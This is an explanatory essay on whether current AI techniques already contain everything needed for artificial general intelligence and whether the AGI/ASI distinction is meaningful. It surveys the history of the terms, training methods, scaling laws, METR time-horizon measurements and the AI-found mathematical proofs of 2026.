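# Do the Pieces for Artificial General Intelligence Already Exist, and Is the Line Between AGI and ASI Meaningful?

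## What AGI and ASI mean, and how current AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither term has an agreed definition, but these are close to the ones Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms people at that one task but is neither an AGI nor an ASI by these definitions.

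Some researchers think the techniques behind today's systems already contain everything that AGI, and perhaps ASI, requires, while others think at least one component is still missing. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI and ASI are distinct levels of capability or just two marks that people have drawn on a single scale.

### Where the terms come from

The idea of a machine far above human ability is older than the terms AGI and ASI. The statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, and called the result an "intelligence explosion." He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent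 machine within the twentieth century. His definition has no intermediate stage at which a machine only equals a person.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about future wars, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The term referred to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Such systems did not have to be conscious. The definition includes both systems that match the brain and systems that surpass it, which is part of the trouble people have had with the term since.

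Hardly anyone picked up the phrase from Gubrud. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives the history in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI," and Goertzel emailed friends for a less provocative title. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI," which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favored. But that term implied that existing programs were weak, which was hard to say of the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether programs can have minds. Goertzel said in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that "Artificial General Intelligence"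 lacked "a certain pizazz." His more serious reservation was that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

The usual definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," from dealing with people to doing original science. Bostrom's wording excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For instance, you cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom later described superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest," a wording quoted by the introductory website AISafety.info.

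A common rival definition counts a system as AGI if it can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, and OpenAI's founding charter has a similar test. Forecasts depend heavily on the milestone chosen. In a 2023 expert survey discussed in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues also find that much disagreement remains even when people share both a definition and the evidence.

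Popular usage is even looser. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that many people now say "AGI" when they mean ASI, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

### How a current system is built

The strongest general systems of 2026 are built in broadly the same way. Developers pretrain a large neural network on data, train it further by reinforcement learning, and run it with long reasoning, tools and stored notes. This report calls that process the *current recipe*. A neural network of this kind is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training changes the weights but running the finished system does not, a difference that matters for much of the dispute.

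**Pretraining.** What goes in is an enormous body of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity it pushes down, the *loss*, is

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the token at position i. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.7 to the loss. If it gave one in a thousand, the position adds about 6.9. As *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, points out, the text needs no labels. The next word is its own answer key.

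This training produces a *base model*, which only continues text. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas argues that this narrow task calls for broad abilities, because predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

**Fine-tuning and preference tuning.** A base model given a question may respond with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example instructions paired with good responses, still training it to predict the next token, so that it follows instructions and can keep to a required format. Usually they also do preference tuning, in which they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its scores to adjust the first. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this stage, describes fine-tuning as teaching form and preference tuning as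 teaching taste.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** trains a model on problems whose answers a program can verify, such as math problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. For each problem x, the model generates a reasoning trace z and an answer y. The program returns a reward R, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning on expert solutions, which pushes the model toward the particular trace an expert wrote, while reinforcement learning strengthens any trace that ends in a correct answer, including one that no person would have written.

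In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the model attempts the same problem several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The two successes then score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25 (some versions rescale the scores), and the update makes the successful traces more likely and the others less so. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Verma goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model has without expanding them. But that conclusion is based on runs that used one or a few graphics processors, and it is unclear how well it applies to training at the largest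 laboratories.

Once training ends, developers normally freeze the model's weights and release them as a fixed file, which conversations with the system do not change. One reason is that retraining can damage skills the model already has. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives another reason. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply only to the exact weights that were tested. The paper argues that losing this certification, rather than computing time, is the main obstacle to letting a deployed model keep learning. If that is right, frozen weights are partly a product decision and are not in themselves evidence of a technical limit.

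Everything that follows happens with the weights fixed.

**Long reasoning at run time** means that the model generates a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers a prompt. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so writing more of this text lets the model do more computation on the problem and store partial results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including the use of extra computing power at run time. Larger initial training runs also continue to help.

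**Tools.** The model receives a task and descriptions of the tools it can use, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. When it outputs a request in the right format, ordinary software outside the model carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. A system that repeats this loop until the task is finished is called an *agent*.

A model that reasons well is not necessarily a good agent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test of a version of the model that had gone through reasoning training without any records of tool use. After the same introductory agent training, it did substantially worse than a competing base model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use records to the pretraining data closed much of the gap, and later reinforcement learning also ran more stably and reached a higher level of performance. The improvement came from more data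 of the right kind, without a new learning method. People who think AGI requires no missing pieces tend to have this sort of result in mind, though this one comes from a single team working on a single model.

**Stored notes.** An agent can also save text about its experience and the feedback it receives to a file or database, then load it in a later session as a reminder. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that keep their weights frozen and save what they gain from feedback in such a store. The store helped on some tasks and made no difference on others. Whether such notes count as learning is one of the main disputes about which pieces of AGI are missing.

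**Teams of agents.** Since the system is a file, anyone who has it can run many identical copies at once. Given a large goal, the copies can work on separate parts or compete to achieve the whole, and their work is combined into one result. Genewein and colleagues mention tournaments in which agents propose rival hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

By late 2026, AI systems had constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues, who list these feats, judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI. Such a mix of strengths and weaknesses is usually called a *jagged profile*.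 Other researchers think AGI has already arrived.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

A *missing component* here is an ability that AGI needs and that the current recipe cannot supply through more scale or ordinary engineering. Many current weaknesses do not meet this definition. If a longer training run or better note-keeping software would fix a weakness, no component is missing. People who claim that something is missing usually mean that AGI will take a *paradigm shift*, a change to the basic architecture or learning method. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, makes this kind of complaint. He argues that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better, whereas today's models have to train on the entire internet.

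Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Genewein and colleagues agree that intelligence forms a continuum. They measure it by an agent's average performance over all the tasks a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily, and the human level has no special place on that scale. They still want "ASI" to mean a clear step above AGI, which is consistent with a continuum because two points on it can be very far apart.

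Whether the pieces for AGI already exist and whether the line between AGI and ASI is meaningful are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Airspeed is continuous, but propellers stop working effectively well below the speeds that jets reach, so a smooth scale does not guarantee that one technique will cover all of it. A difference in kind does not always require a new technique either, since the same burner that heats water also turns it into steam.

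Researchers combine the answers in ways that bear this out. Goertzel thinks the human level is an arbitrary point on a continuous scale. He also considers present systems incomplete, since he finds that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas believes AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. He treats level of intelligence as independent of generality, so in his view nothing was missing for AGI, but superintelligence is still a further matter. Genewein and colleagues list both scaling and paradigm shifts among the possible routes from AGI to ASI without committing to either, and their distinction between the two levels holds whichever route works. Their list also shows that the question about missing pieces is ambiguous, because the current approach might be enough for AGI but not for ASI. Anyone who says the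 pieces already exist therefore has to specify whether they mean the pieces for AGI or for ASI.

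## Four things meant by "the pieces already exist"

People who say that the pieces for AGI already exist may mean any of four things:

- **The ideas claim:** every important idea that AGI needs is already somewhere in the published literature.
- **The scaling claim:** the current recipe will reach AGI with more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering.
- **The assembly claim:** the components exist, but it will take a new architecture to join them.
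- **The arrival claim:** someone has already built AGI.

If AGI has arrived, the recipe behind it was enough and the ideas were available. But the availability of the ideas doesn't imply that AGI has arrived, since they could all be in print without anyone knowing which ones matter. The scaling and assembly claims contradict each other, because a recipe that is enough by itself does not need a new architecture.

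### Are the key ideas already in print?

In *Deep Learning*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2019) traces many of the basic ideas of modern AI to work his Munich laboratory published in 1990 and 1991. His list includes pretraining, distillation (training one network to imitate another) and a relative of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. One 1991 system was a stack of networks in which each network predicted its next input and passed upward only what it failed to predict. By 1993 it could learn tasks that required more than 1,000 successive steps of computation, on computers about a million times slower per dollar than today's.

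But these are ideas about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and Schmidhuber does not claim that they amount to AGI. He came closer to that claim in a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, where he said that the essence of intelligence would fit into "ten lines of pseudocode or something." He also said that the field was "rather close to the final solution," which implies that part of it was still to be found.

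John Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, now runs a small AGI company called Keen Technologies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* episode in 2022, he bet that AGI needs fewer than six more key insights, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. Fridman then read out Carmack's earlier prediction that clear antecedents of all the remaining steps are "already buried somewhere in the vast literature of today." Carmack replied, "I think that's likely the case." The two statements are compatible if the missing insights are about which old ideas to revive and how to combine them. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), Carmack mentioned work from the 1970s to the 1990s that may have failed only because researchers were running it on one-megahertz computers. According to the summary of a later talk, Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025),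 he is still working on fundamental, unsolved problems.

Carmack expects so few insights because he thinks a handful of relatively simple ideas produced the last decade's progress in machine learning. He also argues that the finished program will be short, because all of a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he puts the brain's share at about 40 megabytes. He concludes that the code for AGI will run to a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. This is a decent argument that the program is short, but not that it is easy to find. Forty megabytes is 320 million bits, so there are 2^320,000,000 possible programs of that length, and ours took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

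The ideas claim is also hard to refute, because people can find antecedents for almost anything in hindsight. For example, Schmidhuber says that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used elements of a design he published in 2015, in which one network learns by reinforcement to query a second, predictive network. He says it also used elements of a 2018 refinement that merges the two networks by distillation. The designs are broadly similar, but nobody could have built R1 from the 2015 paper alone, because no language model of the time solved enough problems for reinforcement learning to build on. The ideas claim would be false if AGI turned out to depend on an idea with no antecedent in print. It would be much more useful if its supporters named the papers in advance.

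### Complete recipes that are far too slow

Taken literally, the claim that the ideas already exist has been true for decades. Computer scientists have published complete methods for very general problem solving, but these methods are far too slow to be practical.

Leonid Levin described the oldest of them in 1973. *Levin search* applies to any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share of about 2^−ℓ of the running time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If some program of ℓ bits can find and check the answer in t steps, the whole search takes at most about

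T = 2^ℓ × t

steps. The factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem gets, so in a theorist's sense Levin search is as fast as the best program there is, up to a constant.

That constant makes the search impractical. For a program of 100 bits, or about thirteen characters of code, it is roughly 10^30, so finding a program that solves the problem in a microsecond would take about 40 quadrillion years. Faster computers barely help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and a fourfold increase lets Levin search reach programs just two bits longer in the same time. At that pace, each additional character of code takes four years of growth, so reaching Schmidhuber's ten lines, at perhaps 400 characters, would take 1,600 years.

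*AIXI*, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, extends the idea from single problems to acting in an unknown world. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights as evidence comes in, then picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No other agent does better when averaged over all those environments with the same weights. No computer can run AIXI, but computable approximations exist. Hutter's version considers only programs of up to ℓ bits that run for up to t steps, and it still needs on the order of 2^ℓ × t steps per action. Genewein and colleagues note that such approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains.

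Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003) is a program that can rewrite itself. It contains a description of its own code and searches for a proof that some change would increase its expected reward. When it finds a proof, it makes the change, which may be to the proof search itself. Every rewrite is provably an improvement under the machine's built-in assumptions. But the first useful proof could take arbitrarily long to find, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some real improvements cannot be proved.

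If these count as pieces of AGI, the statement is true but worthless. It needs an efficiency condition requiring that the known ideas can produce AGI with amounts of computing power and data that people can obtain. But under that condition, whatever makes a slow method fast is also a piece. In chess, for example, trying every line of play would give perfect play but is useless in practice, and someone who knew only that method would lack nearly everything that makes a chess engine work. Genewein and colleagues point out that progress in such domains came from more efficient search, including rules of thumb and estimates of how good a position is.

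### Is the current recipe enough?

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Days earlier DeepMind had presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack objected that Gato had learned the games from other reinforcement learning programs rather than by itself, and that each game still came with a reward function written by hand.

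De Freitas meant more by "scale" than larger models. He also listed more efficient models, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data as remaining work. He named S4, an architecture that handles long sequences without the transformer's attention mechanism, as an example of the memory research still needed. So even the best-known statement of the scaling claim allowed for changes to the network.

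The blog post _AGI, ASI, A*I_ quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the pace of improvement so far suggests "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027." But that pace reflects inventions researchers made along the way, so it is better evidence that progress will continue than that no further inventions are necessary. In the same post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed," and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

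The scaling claim would be true if a laboratory reached AGI by scaling up current methods and fixing ordinary engineering problems. It would be false if some ability that AGI needs did not improve as models grew, and improved only after researchers changed the method.

Reasoning models are difficult to reconcile with this claim, because the 2022 recipe did not include large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or long reasoning at run time. OpenAI introduced both with its o1 model in September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a competition for strong American high school math students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

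This training could be counted as either an old piece or a new one. Its ingredients were all old, since reinforcement learning goes back decades, researchers had been prompting models to write out their steps since at least 2022, and the underlying network was still a transformer. But the training now rewarded right answers instead of likely text, and developers could scale a new quantity, the computation a model uses at run time. Genewein and colleagues write that increasing this computation expands what a model can do to some degree independently of the model's size, though with today's models the gains level off fairly quickly.

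Reasoning models probably recombined existing ideas but added something to the recipe. They fit the ideas claim well. They count against the scaling claim as many people understood it in 2022, when it meant mostly larger models and more data, but not against the 2026 version, because the recipe now includes them. The scaling claim can never fail if "the current recipe" expands to include whatever works next. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ raises a similar worry by asking where the field would be if people had said three years earlier that they needed nothing else. To be testable, the scaling claim has to come with a date and a list of permitted changes.

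### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues draw such a line. Their "current paradigm" is close to the current recipe. They call improvements *evolutions* of this paradigm when a very large research community is already pursuing them with frontier-scale models. Examples are more flexible tool use, continual learning, external memory, and architectures such as S4 and Mamba, which need computation proportional to the input's length rather than to its square.

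*Paradigm shifts* are more drastic changes, such as "completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures." Possible examples include networks of spiking neurons, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to turn to paradigm shifts mainly when the evolutions reach their limits, and think it nearly impossible to predict what the shifts will be.

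The distinction is useful but depends partly on what researchers happen to be working on. Replacing the attention mechanism counts as an evolution, though many people would call it a change of basic architecture. Robust internal world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions, also count as an evolution, but explicit representations of world models count as a possible paradigm shift. So someone who says AGI needs no paradigm shift, in this sense, may still expect systems to change a great deal.

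In the November 11, 2026 version of their report, Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe falls short of AGI, and they consider some evolutions of it necessary. Yet in the closing summary they leave open whether the present approach, with or without extensions, can reach AGI. In their discussion of bottlenecks, they reject pure scaling of pretraining but suggest that the paradigm may develop fairly smoothly toward AGI and beyond, more by adding components than by replacing them.

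The passages do not fit together perfectly. The most natural reading is that the consensus concerns the current recipe, and that how far extensions of it can go remains open. On that reading, the consensus is much less damaging to the scaling claim than it first appears. Even De Freitas, who wanted better memory and new architectures for it, could nearly agree. A problem that made training on large, pre-collected datasets unworkable would do more damage. Genewein and colleagues name hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, as one candidate, because the training data has no labels showing how uncertain its contents are. They add that this problem and the other candidates have eased somewhat in newer models.

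### Do the components need a new architecture?

Goertzel thinks that language models can be a valuable part of an AGI but should not be its center. His open-source project, Hyperon, is a framework for combining them with other methods. Its core is a shared graph that stores both facts and programs as entries that other programs can read and rewrite. Logical inference, evolutionary search for new programs, and neural networks all work on this graph. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, another can use its partial results to make progress. For example, a language model might generate a hypothesis, and a logic engine could check it against the facts already in the graph.

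Carmack has some sympathy with this view, although his approach differs. He told Dallas Innovates that the tools of deep learning will almost certainly get researchers to AGI. But he also said that human thinking combines supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and "we don't have the final synthesis of all that yet."

Today's agents already join components to some extent by connecting a language model to search engines, code interpreters and files of notes, but the language model stays in control and the parts mostly exchange text. If adding more such tools is enough for AGI, the assembly claim is false and joining the pieces was ordinary engineering. Goertzel is right only if closer integration supplies abilities that a language model with tools cannot reach at any realistic scale. The leading general systems of 2026 do not use Hyperon's design, so the evidence that it is necessary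 is still mostly theoretical. The assembly claim is also an odd way of saying that the pieces exist, because if AGI needs a new architecture and nobody has a working one, that architecture is itself a missing piece.

### Does the finished system exist?

Agüera y Arcas makes the arrival claim, dating AGI to the first large language models. The claim meets the efficiency condition because the systems are already running. Whether it is true depends on which tasks count and how well a system has to do them, which is why Genewein and colleagues can judge similar systems not yet general enough. AGI requires typical human ability on most cognitive tasks, not all, so a single failure does not refute the claim, but failure across a whole class of tasks could. An example would be a system that could not learn a new job over several months as an ordinary employee does.

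## The argument that current techniques are enough

The case for the scaling claim, that the current recipe is enough for AGI, has four premises:

1. Performance rises predictably with computing power and better algorithms.
2. The gains spread to cognitive tasks in general.
3. Ordinary engineering can fix the faults that remain.
4. If something is missing after all, researchers will find it soon, with AI systems to help them.

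The last premise is a fallback. It gives people who doubt the recipe a reason to expect AGI soon anyway.

### Does performance rise predictably?

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation in the training run, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the *reducible loss*. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found an exponent of about 0.05 for computation, and some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. (Their own formula left out E, which later researchers added.)

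Forecasters usually put *effective compute* into such formulas, meaning physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computation. Together that makes

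1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

or roughly elevenfold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the reducible loss falls by 11%. Halving it takes about a million times as much effective compute (2^20). That is six years of growth at this pace, and the next halving takes another million-fold increase.

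Even when returns shrink this fast, a small drop in loss per token matters because loss adds up over every token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the average loss per token of the company's base models on code held back from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics." The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over a passage of 100 tokens. Since e^15 is about 3.3 million, the newer model gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

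The same figures make the word "predictably" harder to defend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In the worked example, an 11% cut from a loss of 0.9 is at most 0.1 a year, so OpenAI's loss fell at about a fifth of that rate before February 2026 and about one and a half times that rate afterwards. With an exponent of 0.05, effective compute would have to grow at least 45-fold a year to explain the recent rate.

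OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, whereas a scaling law relates loss to computation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart but would like to see training computation on the horizontal axis. The difference matters because companies choose what to use computation for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. The acceleration since then may have come as much from new methods as from scale. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027.

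Some of the pattern could also be an artifact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for the different way OpenAI has split text into tokens since GPT-4o.

Growth in effective compute also depends on new ideas. Better algorithms account for about 45% of the elevenfold yearly increase, measured on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues attribute these gains largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, so supporters of the scaling claim can fairly count them as ordinary engineering. Spending supports the claim less well, because ten more years of 2.5-fold growth would turn a budget of $1 billion into more than $9 trillion. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would rise 4.5-fold a year, and reducible loss would fall by about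 7% a year instead of 11%. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that gains from compute are becoming less reliable.

Developers could run out of data before they run out of money. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a developer should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Computation grows with the product of the two, so a fourfold increase in computation calls for twice as much text. Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion usable tokens of text, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. The usual reply, which Genewein and colleagues find plausible, is that models can produce new data by acting in simulations and in the real world. OpenAI's recent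 training losses show that pretraining had not stalled by late 2026. But data from a model's own attempts is most useful when the good attempts can be told from the bad, and for many kinds of work that is expensive to do.

Predicting a model's loss is also different from predicting its abilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis." According to overfeed.news' summary, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7, but the summary does not list them. It adds that step-by-step reasoning does not lower this kind of loss, so the loss figure does not reflect one of the main improvements since 2024. Genewein and colleagues find that scaling laws have predicted abilities well over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes fail. The premise is well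 supported for loss, but much less so for the abilities that make up AGI.

### Do the gains spread to other tasks?

The best-known attempt to measure ability directly comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. A model then attempts the same tasks, and the analysts fit a curve of the form

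P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily work for five hours. It may finish in minutes, or fail in minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

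This growth has surprised people who follow it closely. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's figure of 27 hours isn't directly comparable with her guess, because it comes from harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, also put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November rate shows no slowdown yet.

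How far can anyone trust these numbers? The rate of growth is more reliable than the hours:

- **Human times.** METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the measure, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the rest.
- **Errors in those times.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.
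- **Choice of tasks.** When METR revised its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.
- **An uneven scale.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

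Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has even steps the way a thermometer does, so a straight line on one chart can be a curve on another. This equally weakens the claims that ability grows exponentially and that returns are diminishing.

For AGI, METR's choice of tasks is a bigger worry. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's main tasks are of that kind. Its November update also tested models on work that needs judgment, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress in three measures, all concentrated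 in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

Data from inside the companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The comparison is rough because Naam converted scores on a separate benchmark index into METR's hours, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Everyday research is messier than a benchmark task, which has a clear goal and a way of scoring the result.

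### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives the most striking support for the view that current techniques generalize. In September 2026 OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

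As far as the companies have described it, this work used only current techniques: pretrained models with further training in reasoning, agents working in parallel, and software that checks the output. The website overfeed.news also credits the mathematical results to a model with a much lower pretraining loss than GPT-4. Problems like these were far beyond the models of 2024, and solving them did not require a new architecture.

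People also contributed ideas, though how much they contributed to OpenAI's proof is disputed. A comment in *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the account of the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the problem for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had released Lean proofs of related results. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies seeing their work. In November the pair released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down without any outside force, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month. If a human idea did reach OpenAI's model, its proof would be weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas alone, but still evidence of very strong mathematical ability.

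Mathematics is an unusually favorable case because Lean rejects every faulty proof, so ten thousand agents can try bad ideas at little risk. No such checker exists for a business plan or a legal strategy. The results also don't settle whether AGI is near, because AGI requires breadth, and a new proof only shows greater depth in one area of a system with uneven abilities. But a proof that no mathematician had found does refute one popular argument that a component is missing, which is that systems trained on human text can only repeat what people have already written.

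The gains seem to spread, but unevenly. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If that continues, judgment is only lagging behind other abilities, and the scaling claim still holds. If it stops while coding and mathematics keep improving, judgment will look much more like a component that current techniques lack.

### Are the remaining faults only handicaps?

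Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the third premise its best-known name, "unhobbling," in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that models were already far more capable than they seemed, but that the way developers ran them severely limited what they could do. For instance, a chatbot had to answer a hard math problem with the first thing it produced, while a person would use scratch paper. Unhobbling meant removing such limits. He reported that on one set of METR's agent tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time as a base model, 20% with the fine-tuning it had at release, and nearly 40% after better fine-tuning, tools and agent software.

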